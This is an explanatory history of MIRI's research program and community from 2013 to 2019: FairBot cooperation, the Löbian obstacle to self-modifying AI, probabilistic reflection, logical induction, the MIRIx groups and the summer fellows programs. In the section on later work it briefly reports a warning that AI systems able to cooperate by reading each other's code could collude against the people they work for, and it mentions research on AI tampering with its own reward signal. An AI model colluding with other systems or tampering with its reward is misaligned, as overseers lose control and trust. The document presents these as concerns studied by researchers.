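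A reader who knows some provability logic can check the FairBot proof in a few minutes. The harder part was finding a program simple enough to analyse and noticing that its behaviour followed from a theorem from 1955. The work suited people who knew some logic and could turn a philosophical question into a definition. Experience of building AI systems was of little use, although two of the paper's authors wrote a program to check the results. The September workshop was similar. MIRI reports that participants extended the cooperation framework, brainstormed "well-posed problems" in decision theory and made up new puzzles.

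The paper answers "no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. Real agents do not exchange source code with perfect reliability, and even versions of the programs that limit their search might need impossibly long computations.

### An agent that cannot trust its successor

Löb's theorem is a problem for designers of self-improving AI. Suppose a theory T that includes PA proves its own soundness for every sentence, so that T ⊢ (□φ → φ) for every φ, where □ now means provability in T. Then, by Löb's theorem, T ⊢ φ for every φ, so T proves "0 = 1" and is useless.

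In MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), an interview by Luke Muehlhauser, Fallenstein derived the obstacle from Löb's theorem with a toy model, an AI that takes an action only if it can prove that the outcome is good. The AI can prove that a new version of itself with the same goals and rule will act only on such proofs. To conclude that the outcomes will be good, it would need □φ → φ (if φ is provable, then φ is true) for every φ, and Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove that. The AI therefore cannot approve even a close copy of itself on these grounds.

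One remedy is to give the first AI a stronger system than its successor's by adding an axiom that the successor's system is sound. But each later successor then needs a weaker system than the one before, until the systems cannot get any weaker. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff wanted tiling agents, whose pattern would repeat indefinitely, like tiles on a floor.

Fallenstein's approach took its name, parametric polymorphism, from programming, where the phrase describes code written once to work on any type of data. In one formulation, every agent in the sequence uses the same theory T. It consists of PA, a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, and a rule of limited trust:

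If κ > 0, then □φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1).

If T proves something about κ, an agent that uses T may therefore conclude the same thing about κ − 1, unless κ is zero. Suppose each agent's goal is to keep something safe for κ steps. If the successor proves that it will keep the thing safe for κ steps, the predecessor may conclude that the successor will keep it safe for κ − 1 steps. The predecessor can keep it safe during the first step, so it can approve a successor with the same theory and goal.

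This escapes Löb's theorem because T cannot prove that κ is greater than zero, so it never proves □φ → φ outright. Induction shows that T is sound. If κ is 0, the rule holds trivially. If all of T's theorems are true when κ is some number n, the rule is also true when κ is n + 1, so the theorems are true for every value of κ. The guarantee is odd because it covers only κ steps, and nobody specifies κ. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses two constructions that let agents activate successors without falling below a set level of deductive power. It describes them as clever but with "a nonstandard flavor". It also considers the simpler safeguard of restricting which parts of its own source code a machine may rewrite.

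Yudkowsky brought a draft on tiling agents to the April workshop, revised it heavily after the progress there and released it in June. In his LessWrong announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, he wrote that technical methods can avoid the obstacle but that the underlying puzzles are only partly solved. The largest remaining gap concerned agents that act on probabilities. A proof stays valid however much an agent learns later, but a probability can fall with new evidence, so methods for proof-based agents do not carry over directly.

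### Truth and probability

Christiano's work began with a related limit that Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s. A sufficiently expressive language cannot consistently define truth for its own sentences. If it could, someone could write a sentence that amounted to "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly when it was false.

Christiano's idea was to give sentences probabilities instead, and he brought it to the four-person workshop of November 2012. The resulting paper, "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, adds a symbol P to the language so that sentences can refer to the system's own probabilities. Let ℙ(φ) be the probability that the system actually gives to φ. The reflection principle requires that, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

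if a < ℙ(φ) < b, then ℙ(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

So if the system gives φ a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, it assigns probability 1 to the statement that this probability is in that range. It can determine its own probability to any precision, but the principle does not require it to determine the exact value.

This small gap is enough to avoid the paradox. Take a sentence G that is equivalent to "P(G) is less than one half". If the system gave G a probability below one half, the reflection principle would require it to give "P(G) is less than one half" probability 1. It would then have to give G probability 1 too, which is a contradiction. If it gave G a probability above one half, the same principle would require it to give G probability 0, which is also a contradiction. But it can give G a probability of exactly one half. It then gives probability 1 to the claim that P(G) is within a billionth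 of one half, or within any other positive margin, but only probability one half to the claim that P(G) is below one half.

The authors used a fixed-point theorem to show that probabilities satisfying the principle exist, but did not show how to compute them. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) described the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. MIRI also hoped that probabilistic logic might help solve the tiling problem, but the result itself did not solve it.

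The paper was difficult for newcomers. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* came from someone who had gone through it twice and expected readers to know Tarski's theorem already. Another follow-up, *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, grew out of discussions at a MIRIx workshop in Seattle, where its author hoped to prove a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem.

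The July workshop took up logical uncertainty, and Abram Demski wrote up its main result, which was negative. Some mathematical statements are about all numbers, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". If such a statement is true, its probability under a sensible prior, meaning an initial assignment of probabilities, should rise as more cases are checked. Demski showed that some priors that allow true "for all" statements to be learned can still give zero probability to true statements one level more complex, which have the form "for every x there is a y". This is a serious defect because no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero under the ordinary updating rule.

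Fallenstein later admitted that participants ran into trouble in July because they did not know the logician Haim Gaifman's earlier work on the subject well enough. She called this avoidable but not typical. Work on the subject eventually led to logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that a MIRI team published in 2016.

### Seven reports at once

The draft on tiling agents had taken about two months of researchers' time, so MIRI looked for ways to publish that took less time. Yudkowsky posted his thoughts on one problem in a Facebook group, and Robby Bensinger and several others turned them into posts for LessWrong.

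The December workshop differed in that its participants wrote up their seven short reports all at once. A short report lets a newcomer show that he can find a result and explain it, as Nate Soares did. But outsiders have to piece together more from a short report than from a long paper that explains why the problem matters.

Counting the seven reports, Muehlhauser judged that MIRI had produced about as much public research on Friendly AI in 2013 as in the previous twelve years combined, and possibly more. He called this a subjective impression and did not find it surprising, since MIRI had never before made publishing such research its main aim. He also thought Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress from 2000 to 2012, most of it unpublished, than MIRI and its workshops made in 2013.

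### Does the obstacle matter?

Jacob Steinhardt doubted that the Löbian obstacle would trouble any practical system, and argued the point with Fallenstein and Christiano on LessWrong after Fallenstein's interview appeared. He wrote that people predict their own behaviour fairly well without having solved the problem, and that he had seen no argument that AI systems would be different. Researchers also routinely prove facts about programs, even though no method can do so for every possible program, because they can choose programs that are easy to reason about. An AI could do the same, and accept only changes to itself that come with a proof of safety.

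The speed of the work on FairBot and its relatives did not impress him either. He found it unsurprising that new theorems came easily, since MIRI had invented this kind of decision theory and nobody else studied it. He wanted MIRI to give a concrete example of a system that would run into the obstacle. The examples he knew from AI and program verification all suggested that systems would not.

Christiano agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated the importance of the probabilistic result, and that FairBot and similar agents were a toy problem on which people should expect fast progress. But he pointed out that nobody had a formal account of an agent that reasons "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality", and that if people manage something like this informally, there is still something to explain. He rated his own contribution as plausibly but not obviously significant.

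Fallenstein answered that MIRI had started with Steinhardt's proposal. Accepting only changes that have been proved safe seems safe because we assume that a change proved safe is safe. The designers may be able to check the first AI in detail, but they cannot check the millionth, built by a much cleverer predecessor on principles they do not understand. The first AI cannot check it in detail either, so it has to rely on the general claim that its successors will reason correctly, but Löb's theorem blocks that step.

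She also argued that the system would need something close to proof. In the interview, she estimated that a risk below one in 100 billion per rewrite would be enough for a 99% chance that an AI's goals survive billions of rewrites. (For one billion rewrites, the risks add up to at most 1%.) Steinhardt had suggested using martingales, a tool from probability theory, to make failures coincide instead of accumulating independently. Fallenstein accepted that this would allow somewhat larger risks at some steps, but most steps would still need extreme confidence. Experiments could not provide that confidence, because nobody can test in advance how an AI will behave once it has spread through the solar system.

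They narrowed the disagreement. Steinhardt agreed, with some hedging, that he expected there to be a way of reasoning that was closer to human thought than to formal logic and safe enough for an AI that modifies itself. Fallenstein thought this unlikely. She admitted that she could not describe a realistic AI that ran into the obstacle, but said this was because nobody could yet describe a realistic general AI.

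A reader of Yudkowsky's announcement objected more broadly that there were so many possible models of a self-improving AI that work on any one of them was unlikely to be relevant. He asked why logic was a better model than, say, the Chinese economy, which also improves itself. Yudkowsky replied that researchers have to start with some formal model, because they can then say exactly what it fails to do. He thought a list of five important properties that his tiling agents lacked would be significant progress.

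So far, practice has fit Steinhardt's view better. Levine (2026) writes in *Math for AI safety* that even the engineers who design today's AI systems often cannot understand how these systems think, except by reading the text they produce as they reason. Fallenstein had expected a future AI to prove theorems about all its own parts, and systems this opaque are far from that. But her argument was about an AI that must keep its goals through billions of rewrites, and the success of other methods in building AI does not show that they would be safe enough for that.

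### The problems since 2013

Cooperation between programs has attracted researchers well outside MIRI's circle. FairBot as first defined might search for a proof forever. Andrew Critch addressed this in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) with a version that considers only proofs up to some length k. He used a bounded form of Löb's theorem to show that two copies cooperate if k is large enough. How large k must be is an open problem, which Levine suggests to mathematicians new to AI safety. He recommends starting with two specific programs and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate.

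*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026) puts the theory of such length-limited programs into Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each proof. The paper also settles what happens when Critch's version of FairBot, by then called DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), plays a program called CupodBot. Critch and two co-authors had left that question open in 2022. Some other outcomes still depend on unanswered questions about how long the proofs must be, and the computer-checked theorems state this dependence.

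Other researchers have moved away from proofs. Levine describes programs that usually simulate their opponent but occasionally act without simulating it, which stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) had language models write programs that read each other's code, and found that the models devised strategies that adapt to the opponent's program. Levine also warns that AI systems that can cooperate this way could collude against the people they work for, a danger the 2014 paper did not discuss.

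Progress on trusting successors has been slower. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that the results so far covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that look for a good enough option rather than the best one. It also describes the opposite problem to the Löbian obstacle, in which an agent that trusts its future self without reason can put off a task forever because it always expects to do it later.

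Some later writers have tried to change the logic. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a LessWrong post, argues that an agent must already believe, outside its formal system, that the system is sound, and can then extend this belief to other agents' proofs. This describes well how people use mathematics, but the difficulty returns if someone combines the outside belief and the system into a single theory that includes PA, because Löb's theorem applies to that theory too. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and proposes two that do not. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), which studies agents that verify a change before they adopt it, also mentions the obstacle as related work.

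The gap Yudkowsky and Herreshoff left for agents that act on probabilities remained for more than a decade. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that such agents would trust their successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some first results of this kind for updateless decision theory. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole plan of action at once. If its rewards depend only on what it does, and not on how it is built, then any plan that involves self-modification has an equally good counterpart without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

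Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because a single calculation settles every decision in advance and no earlier self has to trust a later one. A more realistic agent chooses one action at a time, but it can then fail to coordinate with itself. For example, suppose an agent must press a green or a red button twice, and forgets its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it believes it pressed red the first time, it presses red again. If they assume that these traps never arise, they can show that such an agent will not want to modify itself. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", since it amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good, and they look for weaker assumptions.

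## How did the MIRIx groups work, and what came of them?

MIRIx groups met in their own cities to study or work on MIRI's research problems, and MIRI reimbursed their expenses. The idea started outside MIRI, when Scott Garrabrant, then at UCLA, wanted to run independent events like MIRI's workshops with a few other people. They first called these "mini MIRI workshops". MIRI asked them to drop the name because it implied that MIRI was running the events, and suggested "MIRIx", after TEDx, the name for independently organised TED-style talks.

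MIRI then offered the same arrangement to others. On its page about the program, MIRI encouraged mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers anywhere to apply. A workshop could be as simple as a few friends reading MIRI's papers together, scribbling on whiteboards and going out to dinner, or it could be several days of research on one problem. MIRI sometimes sent a researcher to a group's first meeting to give tutorials, or had one call in by Skype. MIRI said openly that it wanted more people to think about AI safety, and that it wanted to find researchers to invite to its main workshops or hire.

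By March 2015, MIRI counted 14 active groups and about 85 people who had attended at least one event, roughly six per group. It had hired a participant, James Cook, as a contractor to manage and expand the program, and it was starting to pay especially productive participants for part-time research from home. MIRI sponsored 36 MIRIx events in 2015, according to the annual review by Malo Bourgon, later MIRI's chief operating officer. If the number of groups had not changed, that was two or three events per group, though groups may also have met without claiming expenses. For 2016, MIRI reported only "dozens" of events.

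In March 2019 MIRI reported that several groups were becoming more active. One was starting in Irvine, California, another was restarting in Seattle, and a third was looking for members in Vancouver. The last list on MIRI's page has fifteen groups, including ones in Canberra, Kagoshima, Zagreb and Zurich. MIRI discontinued the program in 2024.

### A meeting in Waterloo

Four people came to a MIRIx workshop at the University of Waterloo, in Canada, on 7 February 2015. The organiser, Sam Eisenstat, described it that night in an email to the local LessWrong mailing list (*MIRIxUW workshop report*, Eisenstat 2015). The group looked at three texts on logical uncertainty, by Benya Fallenstein, Paul Christiano and Abram Demski. They spent most of their time reading through Christiano's paper and discussing whatever they found interesting or confusing.

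They had to work out, for example, what a Bregman divergence was. It measures how far one set of numbers is from another, and Christiano's rule for updating probabilities optimises it. They came to see why that made sense. One member, Tobias, noticed a link between one of Christiano's definitions and quantum logic. He also persuaded Eisenstat that type theory, a branch of logic that programmers use to prove software correct, might help with logical uncertainty.

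Eisenstat's own contribution was to explain why certain methods of assigning probabilities, similar to the one in Fallenstein's text, are dogmatic. A dogmatic method assigns probability 0 or 1 to some statement that nobody can prove or refute, so no later evidence can change that probability. He conjectured that Fallenstein's method had the same defect.

Their main difficulty was a lack of background. Eisenstat listed five fields that the material drew on, including computability theory and information theory. He thought first-order logic was the most important because it came into everything. He suggested that the group help its members learn logic, and offered to lecture. He also passed on a textbook recommendation from Nate Soares, but hadn't read enough of the book to endorse it himself. A group like Waterloo's had to provide its own version of the tutorials that newcomers got at MIRI's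 workshops.

In May, Eisenstat went to the first of MIRI's introductory workshops in Berkeley, where he learned of a conjecture of Garrabrant's. It was an attempt to use the lengths of proofs to answer questions about logical counterfactuals, meaning what would follow if a program did something that it provably does not do. Bourgon recorded that Eisenstat disproved the conjecture and then a revised version, and he later joined MIRI's staff. MIRI had said that it was inviting people who showed promise in MIRIx groups, so the Waterloo meetings may well have got him his place at the workshop. The group probably did more to make him visible than to train him, since he had organised the February meeting himself and was already finding flaws in published ideas then.

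### Advice for the groups

On 9 March 2019, almost five years after the first MIRIx group started, MIRI (2019) published a guide to running one, the *Alignment Research Field Guide*. It compares the alignment problem to a solid iron cube one metre on each side. About 150 people would be strong enough to lift the cube, but only about ten can stand around it. MIRI hoped that local groups would give more people a way to work on the problem, and did not want to become the authority on how to think about it.

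Much of the guide explains how anyone can do real research in a single afternoon, which MIRI was sometimes asked. It advises members to stop thinking of research as a period of study followed by a contribution. Instead, it tells them to write down what confuses them, choose the question that interests them most, and keep restating it until it becomes a claim that is definitely true or false, reading papers when a question requires it. MIRI recommended spending less than half of all meetings on existing material, and ideally less than a third. It wanted people to ask "What are *my* questions in this field?" instead of looking up the field's open problems.

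The guide advises founders to find one or two partners and try doing research with them before inviting three to six more people to a larger meeting. The group should elect a president at that meeting, because someone needs the authority to set an agenda. Members then propose topics, split into small groups for 45 minutes, and regroup to compare notes. On snacks, the guide suggests that organisers ask what a 15% improvement in everyone's thinking and mood would be worth to them.

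MIRI had found that research conversations went best between two people. One, the "transmitter", tries to explain an idea, and the other, the "receiver", tries to understand it by restating it, drawing it or turning it into formal logic. The receiver should assume that the idea has some merit and hold back criticism until it is clear, then criticize it as hard as possible. Anyone else present should speak less than a tenth of the time, mostly to point out where the two are misunderstanding each other.

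The guide is stricter about membership. It tells groups to distinguish visitors from full members and to let named people turn someone away without giving reasons. It also recommends giving new members small tasks first and larger ones later, as in a martial arts school.

MIRI said the guide reflected its experience of why research groups succeed or fail, but it did not compare groups that had followed such advice with groups that had not. It also called its ideas about social dynamics "half-baked". The Waterloo meeting, which spent its time on other people's papers, was close to what the guide warns against. Still, Eisenstat could not have made his conjecture without knowing Fallenstein's method, and members who knew little logic would have struggled to turn their own questions into precise claims.

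### Los Angeles and the Benford test

The most successful group grew out of a problem that Garrabrant was already working on. In his *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, he traces the problem to his first LessWrong post, in June 2013, where he asked how to combine different probabilities for the same event. He was thinking of an agent that treats two facts as separate and later discovers that they are logically equivalent. Over the next year he developed a procedure for assigning probabilities to all the sentences of a theory. It repeatedly finds a set of sentences whose probabilities should add up to one but don't, and adjusts those probabilities.

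In December 2013 Garrabrant described the procedure to Demski, whom he knew only as a smart person from his local LessWrong meetup. Demski told him that it was either wrong or equivalent to Demski's own proposal. Demski had published on the problem in 2012 and had attended MIRI's workshop on it that July. Garrabrant had met, by chance, almost the only other person trying to do the same thing. He later decided that Demski's proposal was better.

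The two of them started the Los Angeles group in April 2014. Garrabrant had still not contacted MIRI, even to apply for a workshop, "because I was dumb". The group first tried to show that his procedure would settle on a stable set of probabilities, but gave up on it after finding that some observations could make a probability fall drastically. In August, Garrabrant and Demski visited MIRI and talked to Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Christiano about, among other things, what probability to give a claim about a very distant digit of a number. Soon afterwards, Garrabrant proposed to the group a new project he called the Benford test.

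Benford's law describes the first digits of many naturally occurring numbers. The digit *d* comes first with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30.1% of the numbers start with a 1. Powers of 3 provably follow the law. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, consider a sequence of powers of 3 that grows extremely fast. The first number is 27 and the second is 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of exponents containing that many 3s, and probably no one will ever know its first digit.

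Suppose someone asks for a quick estimate of the probability that such a number starts with a 1. It either does or doesn't, but the only reasonable answer is about 0.301. An algorithm with limited running time passes the Benford test if its answers approach this value further along the sequence. A programmer could pass the test by writing the value into the code, so the paper also defines a general version. If no quick check can distinguish the truth values of a sequence of statements from flips of a biased coin, the algorithm must learn the coin's bias.

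The group worked on the test for about six months and repeatedly failed to find an algorithm that passed. In March 2015 Garrabrant found one, which he called "really hacky and ugly". It compares candidate probabilities for a statement, using short programs to pick out classes of similar statements. A candidate does well if every class that includes the statement can be narrowed in a simple way so that, among the statements already settled, the proportion that are true is close to the candidate probability.

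Writing this up looked like a chore, so Garrabrant asked Luke Muehlhauser for a summer job at MIRI to do it, and became a contractor. The paper appeared in October 2015 with six authors. Three were from UCLA, Demski was from the University of Southern California, and two gave no institution. According to a MIRI newsletter that the Future of Life Institute carried, Evan Lloyd, one of the UCLA authors, presented the paper on behalf of MIRIxLosAngeles at a conference on artificial general intelligence in summer 2016.

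The paper left two questions open. The first was whether one method could pass the test and also settle on a probability for every statement. The paper's algorithm did well on long sequences, but its probability for a single statement might never settle if the statement could be neither proved nor disproved. The second was whether these final probabilities could be coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability and give every theorem a probability of 1. Demski's earlier method settled on coherent probabilities, but nobody knew how to combine this with passing the test. In Bourgon's account, the two seemed incompatible at the end of 2015.

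### Beliefs as market prices

In February 2016, two months after joining MIRI full time, Garrabrant was walking to work when he noticed that both goals were special cases of the requirement that no gambler with limited money should be able to win an unlimited amount by betting against the probabilities. MIRI published the resulting theory later that year in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which presents it as a stock market.

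Each logical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, a reasoner sets the price of every share to its probability for the sentence. If it gives a sentence a probability of 75%, anyone can buy or sell the share for 75 cents. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction outputs theorems. By day *n*, for instance, it might have output everything that Peano Arithmetic can prove in at most *n* characters.

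A trader is a rule that looks at the prices each day and decides what to buy and sell. To value its holdings, consider every way of calling sentences true or false that does not contradict the published theorems by simple logic. Each of these gives a plausible net worth. A trader *exploits* the market if its plausible net worth never falls below some fixed level, however long it trades, but has no upper limit. The definition that follows is short:

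A market satisfies the **logical induction criterion** if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

A trader is "efficiently computable" if the time it needs to plan its trades for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

To see how bad prices fail this test, suppose the market sells shares of "1 + 1 = 2" for 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 11.

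| After trading on day | Shares | Total cost | Lowest plausible value | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | $5.00 | $0 | −$5.00 |
| 11 | 11 | $5.50 | $11 | +$5.50 |
| 100 | 100 | $50.00 | $100 | +$50.00 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | $500.00 | $1,000 | +$500.00 |

The trader never risks more than $5, but its profit grows forever, so it exploits the market. If the price had risen to $1 on day 11, the profit would have stopped at $5, which the criterion allows. A logical inductor, which is any market that satisfies the criterion, can make mistakes as long as nobody can profit from them indefinitely.

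Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose that "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "A or B" is proved, at least one set of shares must be worth $10. A market that keeps offering such prices is exploitable, so the criterion forces the final probabilities to be coherent. Similarly, in the Benford test, if the price of "the first digit is 1" stayed at 40 cents, a trader could keep selling shares and pay out $1 on only about 30% of them, making roughly 10 cents per share.

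The sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" threatened to break the scheme because it refers to itself, much like the sentence that Christiano's work on probability and truth had to handle. Everyone should buy it below 50 cents and sell it otherwise. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would make it impossible to find a stable price. Jessica Taylor, Garrabrant's colleague at MIRI, pointed out that they could require traders to respond continuously to prices, so that a tiny change in a price causes only a tiny change in the trade. If such a trader buys at one price and sells at another, there must be a price in between at which it does neither.

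On the day of Garrabrant's insight, he and Taylor showed that suitable prices always exist. The algorithm in the paper combines the trading strategies into one "supertrader", which includes more of them each day, and sets prices that this trader cannot exploit. The researchers spent the next six months mainly cleaning up the theory and for much of that time were unsure whether to make it public.

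A logical inductor can often recognise a pattern long before deduction confirms it. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. Running the program would prove each case, but may take far too long. The inductor eventually learns to expect one of the three outputs without waiting for the result. Garrabrant and his co-authors compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could check some of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results and learn to trust the rest.

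MIRI called logical induction possibly its most significant technical result to date. Logical induction also helped with the problem of trusting successors, because a logical inductor comes to trust its own future beliefs in most cases. Outsiders were less enthusiastic about MIRI's research as a whole. In September 2016, the funder Open Philanthropy published what MIRI described as "generally quite critical" reviews of several MIRI papers.

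Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing power very inefficiently, it has no way to choose what is worth thinking about, and its long-run guarantees give little indication of how soon they take effect. The paper lists 17 properties that people have wanted from such a method and shows that the algorithm has 12. One that it lacks, growing certain of a true "for all" statement as more examples come in, conflicts with two that it has. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) also acknowledged in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that how the inductor updates its beliefs is "not very transparent".

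### What the Los Angeles group contributed

In Garrabrant's history, the group played a limited but important part in this. It gave him and Demski a reason to keep meeting, and he first proposed the Benford test there, which became half of the problem that logical induction solved. Its members took part in the six months of failed attempts, and several became co-authors. But Garrabrant says he found the first successful algorithm himself, and the decisive step came almost a year later, when he was on MIRI's staff and could talk to Taylor the same day.

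Garrabrant and Demski met through a LessWrong meetup four months before the group existed. That meeting mattered most, and they might have kept working together whatever the group was called. MIRI's support had a clearer effect on what followed. Garrabrant started a group without having contacted MIRI, visited its office four months later, and had a full-time job there within twenty months. The guide's advice to begin with one or two partners and a question of one's own also fits the Los Angeles group well. Both founders were working at MIRI by the time the guide appeared, so the advice may partly describe what had worked for them.

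### A forum for results

MIRI also gave local researchers a place to publish unfinished work, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which it opened to the public on 18 March 2015 after several months of private use. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) lists early articles by Christiano, Fallenstein, Soares, Vladimir Slepnev and others. According to the forum's welcome post, *Welcome, new contributors!*, many of the first users came from the closed mailing list on decision theory or from LessWrong. MIRI wanted a site where newcomers could find this work and join in, which the mailing list had not allowed.

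MIRI kept the forum separate from LessWrong partly for appearances. The announcement on LessWrong, *New forum for MIRI research*, explained that academics MIRI had sent there wondered why people were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter on the same site as decision theory.

An early version of the forum's rules drew objections because it excluded recent advances in AI and machine learning, and anything that nobody could yet model mathematically. One reader called this an "ivory tower" and argued that theory and practice usually advance together. He would have started with existing systems, such as recommendation engines that show whisky advertisements to alcoholics. A commenter who worked for MIRI replied that the problem is easier with unlimited computing power, and that solving that version first would help with the realistic one. MIRI softened the wording to allow work on AI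 techniques if it bore directly on the forum's topics. Logical induction later took the approach the commenter had defended, developing a precise theory first and leaving efficiency for later, but nobody has yet shown that the theory leads to a practical system.

MIRI's researchers and collaborators made 139 top-level posts on the forum in 2015. Garrabrant began posting to keep himself motivated while working on the Benford paper. Someone in a distant group could show MIRI much more by writing a post than by attending a reading session.

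The forum was less good at bringing in people new to the subject. Arnold wrote in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* (2018) that its design made it hard to maintain and harder to introduce new researchers to. Its replacement, the AI Alignment Forum, also covered other approaches to alignment. According to MIRI's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), newcomers could comment on its posts through LessWrong, and moderators would consider frequent good contributors for membership. MIRI thus reconnected its research forum with LessWrong, three years after separating the two.

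### The other groups

Few groups left as much of a record as the one in Los Angeles. A workshop in Seattle led to a LessWrong post on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic. *Logical Induction* thanks the Los Angeles group and two others, one that met on the chat service Discord and one that spelled its name with the Greek letter chi, but does not say what each contributed. MIRI's last list of groups gives only a place and a contact person for most of them.

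Some of those contacts were already researchers. Tom Everitt, who represented the Canberra group, worked on how to stop an AI from tampering with its own reward signal, and Bourgon mentioned his ideas among the promising ones MIRI had recently discussed. Vanessa Kosoy, another contact, had been a paid research associate of MIRI since 2015. In such cases, a group may be better evidence of where a researcher lived than of how they entered the field.

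At least three of the roughly 85 people who had attended MIRIx groups by early 2015 later worked for MIRI: Garrabrant, Demski and Eisenstat. All three had started or organised a group, and Demski had been to a MIRI workshop before any of the groups existed. MIRI did not publish what became of the ordinary members, who were the most likely to be new to the subject. Some may have gone into AI safety years later without mentioning a reading group.

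Many groups also depended on one or two organisers. The guide advised university groups to prepare younger students to take over when the older ones graduated. The Waterloo group, where Eisenstat had organised the meeting and offered to do the teaching, is not on MIRI's last list. Neither is the Irvine group, which was just starting in 2019.

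## What did the summer fellows programs teach, and whom did they bring in?

MIRI and CFAR ran the summer fellows program every year from 2015 to 2019. It brought newcomers to California to spend two or three weeks with MIRI's researchers and CFAR's instructors, whereas members of a MIRIx group had to teach one another. Fellows learned reasoning techniques and some of MIRI's mathematics, then did research together. MIRI also got to know people it might want to hire.

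### Five summers

Anna Salamon, who ran CFAR, announced the first program on LessWrong on 28 April 2015, and it took place from 7 to 26 July, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. It would go ahead only if CFAR found at least 14 good participants. Readers objected that most people had already made their summer plans, and one suspected that the best candidates were the most likely to have done so. The organisers admitted that the program was a last-minute idea, but said they were pleased with the number and quality of applications.

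The organisers thought they could not have planned the program a year earlier. Concern about AI had become more respectable, so more mathematicians were interested, and CFAR could now run a program for MIRI without narrowing its own appeal. The organisers looked for mathematical aptitude and knowledge but set no formal prerequisites. They expected people with different backgrounds to teach one another.

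The 2016 program began on 19 June, two days after MIRI's colloquium series ended. MIRI called it a smaller and more focused version of the first, with free room and board for everyone. Its 14 participants ranged from undergraduates to startup founders and assistant professors. By 2018 the organisers had renamed it the AI Summer Fellows Program. They returned to the old name in 2019, when CFAR hosted the program at its venue in Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco.

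| Year | Dates | Length | Places | Applications | Places per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 7–26 July | three weeks | at least 14 planned | – | – |
| 2016 | from 19 June | 16 days | 14 attended | – | – |
| 2017 | – | – | 20 | 50 | 40 |
| 2018 | 27 June–14 July | 18 days | 30 | over 170 | under 18 |
| 2019 | 9–24 August | 16 days | – | – | – |

The application figures come from MIRI, which called the 2018 pool "large and extremely strong". In one year, applications more than tripled while places grew by half, so applications per place rose from 2.5 to more than 5.6.

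These ratios are not acceptance rates, because MIRI counted places rather than offers, and some people may have turned an offer down. Some places may also have gone to people who did not apply in the usual way. Six MIRI interns attended in 2018, and MIRI did not say whether they were among the 30. That year's announcement, *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open*, gave a planned size of 20 to 24 participants. Adding the six interns to 24 gives 30, which may be a coincidence. If the 30 did include the interns, applicants were competing for the other 24 places, or about 14 per 100 applications.

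The dates also affected who could come. A reader of the 2018 announcement said that he would have liked to attend, but that the program clashed with three large AI conferences. The organisers replied that academic schedules and staff availability had left them little choice, and promised to check the conference calendar next time. They also started recruiting earlier in 2019. *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* gives a closing date of 31 March, followed by interviews until 17 April and decisions the same month. Successful applicants therefore had more than three months' notice, while in 2015 the first announcement came only ten weeks before the program began.

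### Four skills

From the first year, CFAR promised to improve participants "as far as possible" in four skills. In 2018 one of these was CFAR's own reasoning techniques, including material it usually taught only to people who had already taken an introductory workshop. Another was thinking clearly about philosophical problems, in the manner of Yudkowsky's Sequences. The announcement mentioned anthropics, the study of what people can infer from the fact that they exist to observe anything, as a subject in which it is easy to get "lost in words".

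Participants would also practise forecasting both AI and attempts to make it safe, using material like that in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The remaining skill was technical research, for which CFAR and MIRI offered crash courses in three subjects from MIRI's agenda: reflection, logical uncertainty and decision theory. CFAR and MIRI wanted participants to notice their own habits of thought while they worked.

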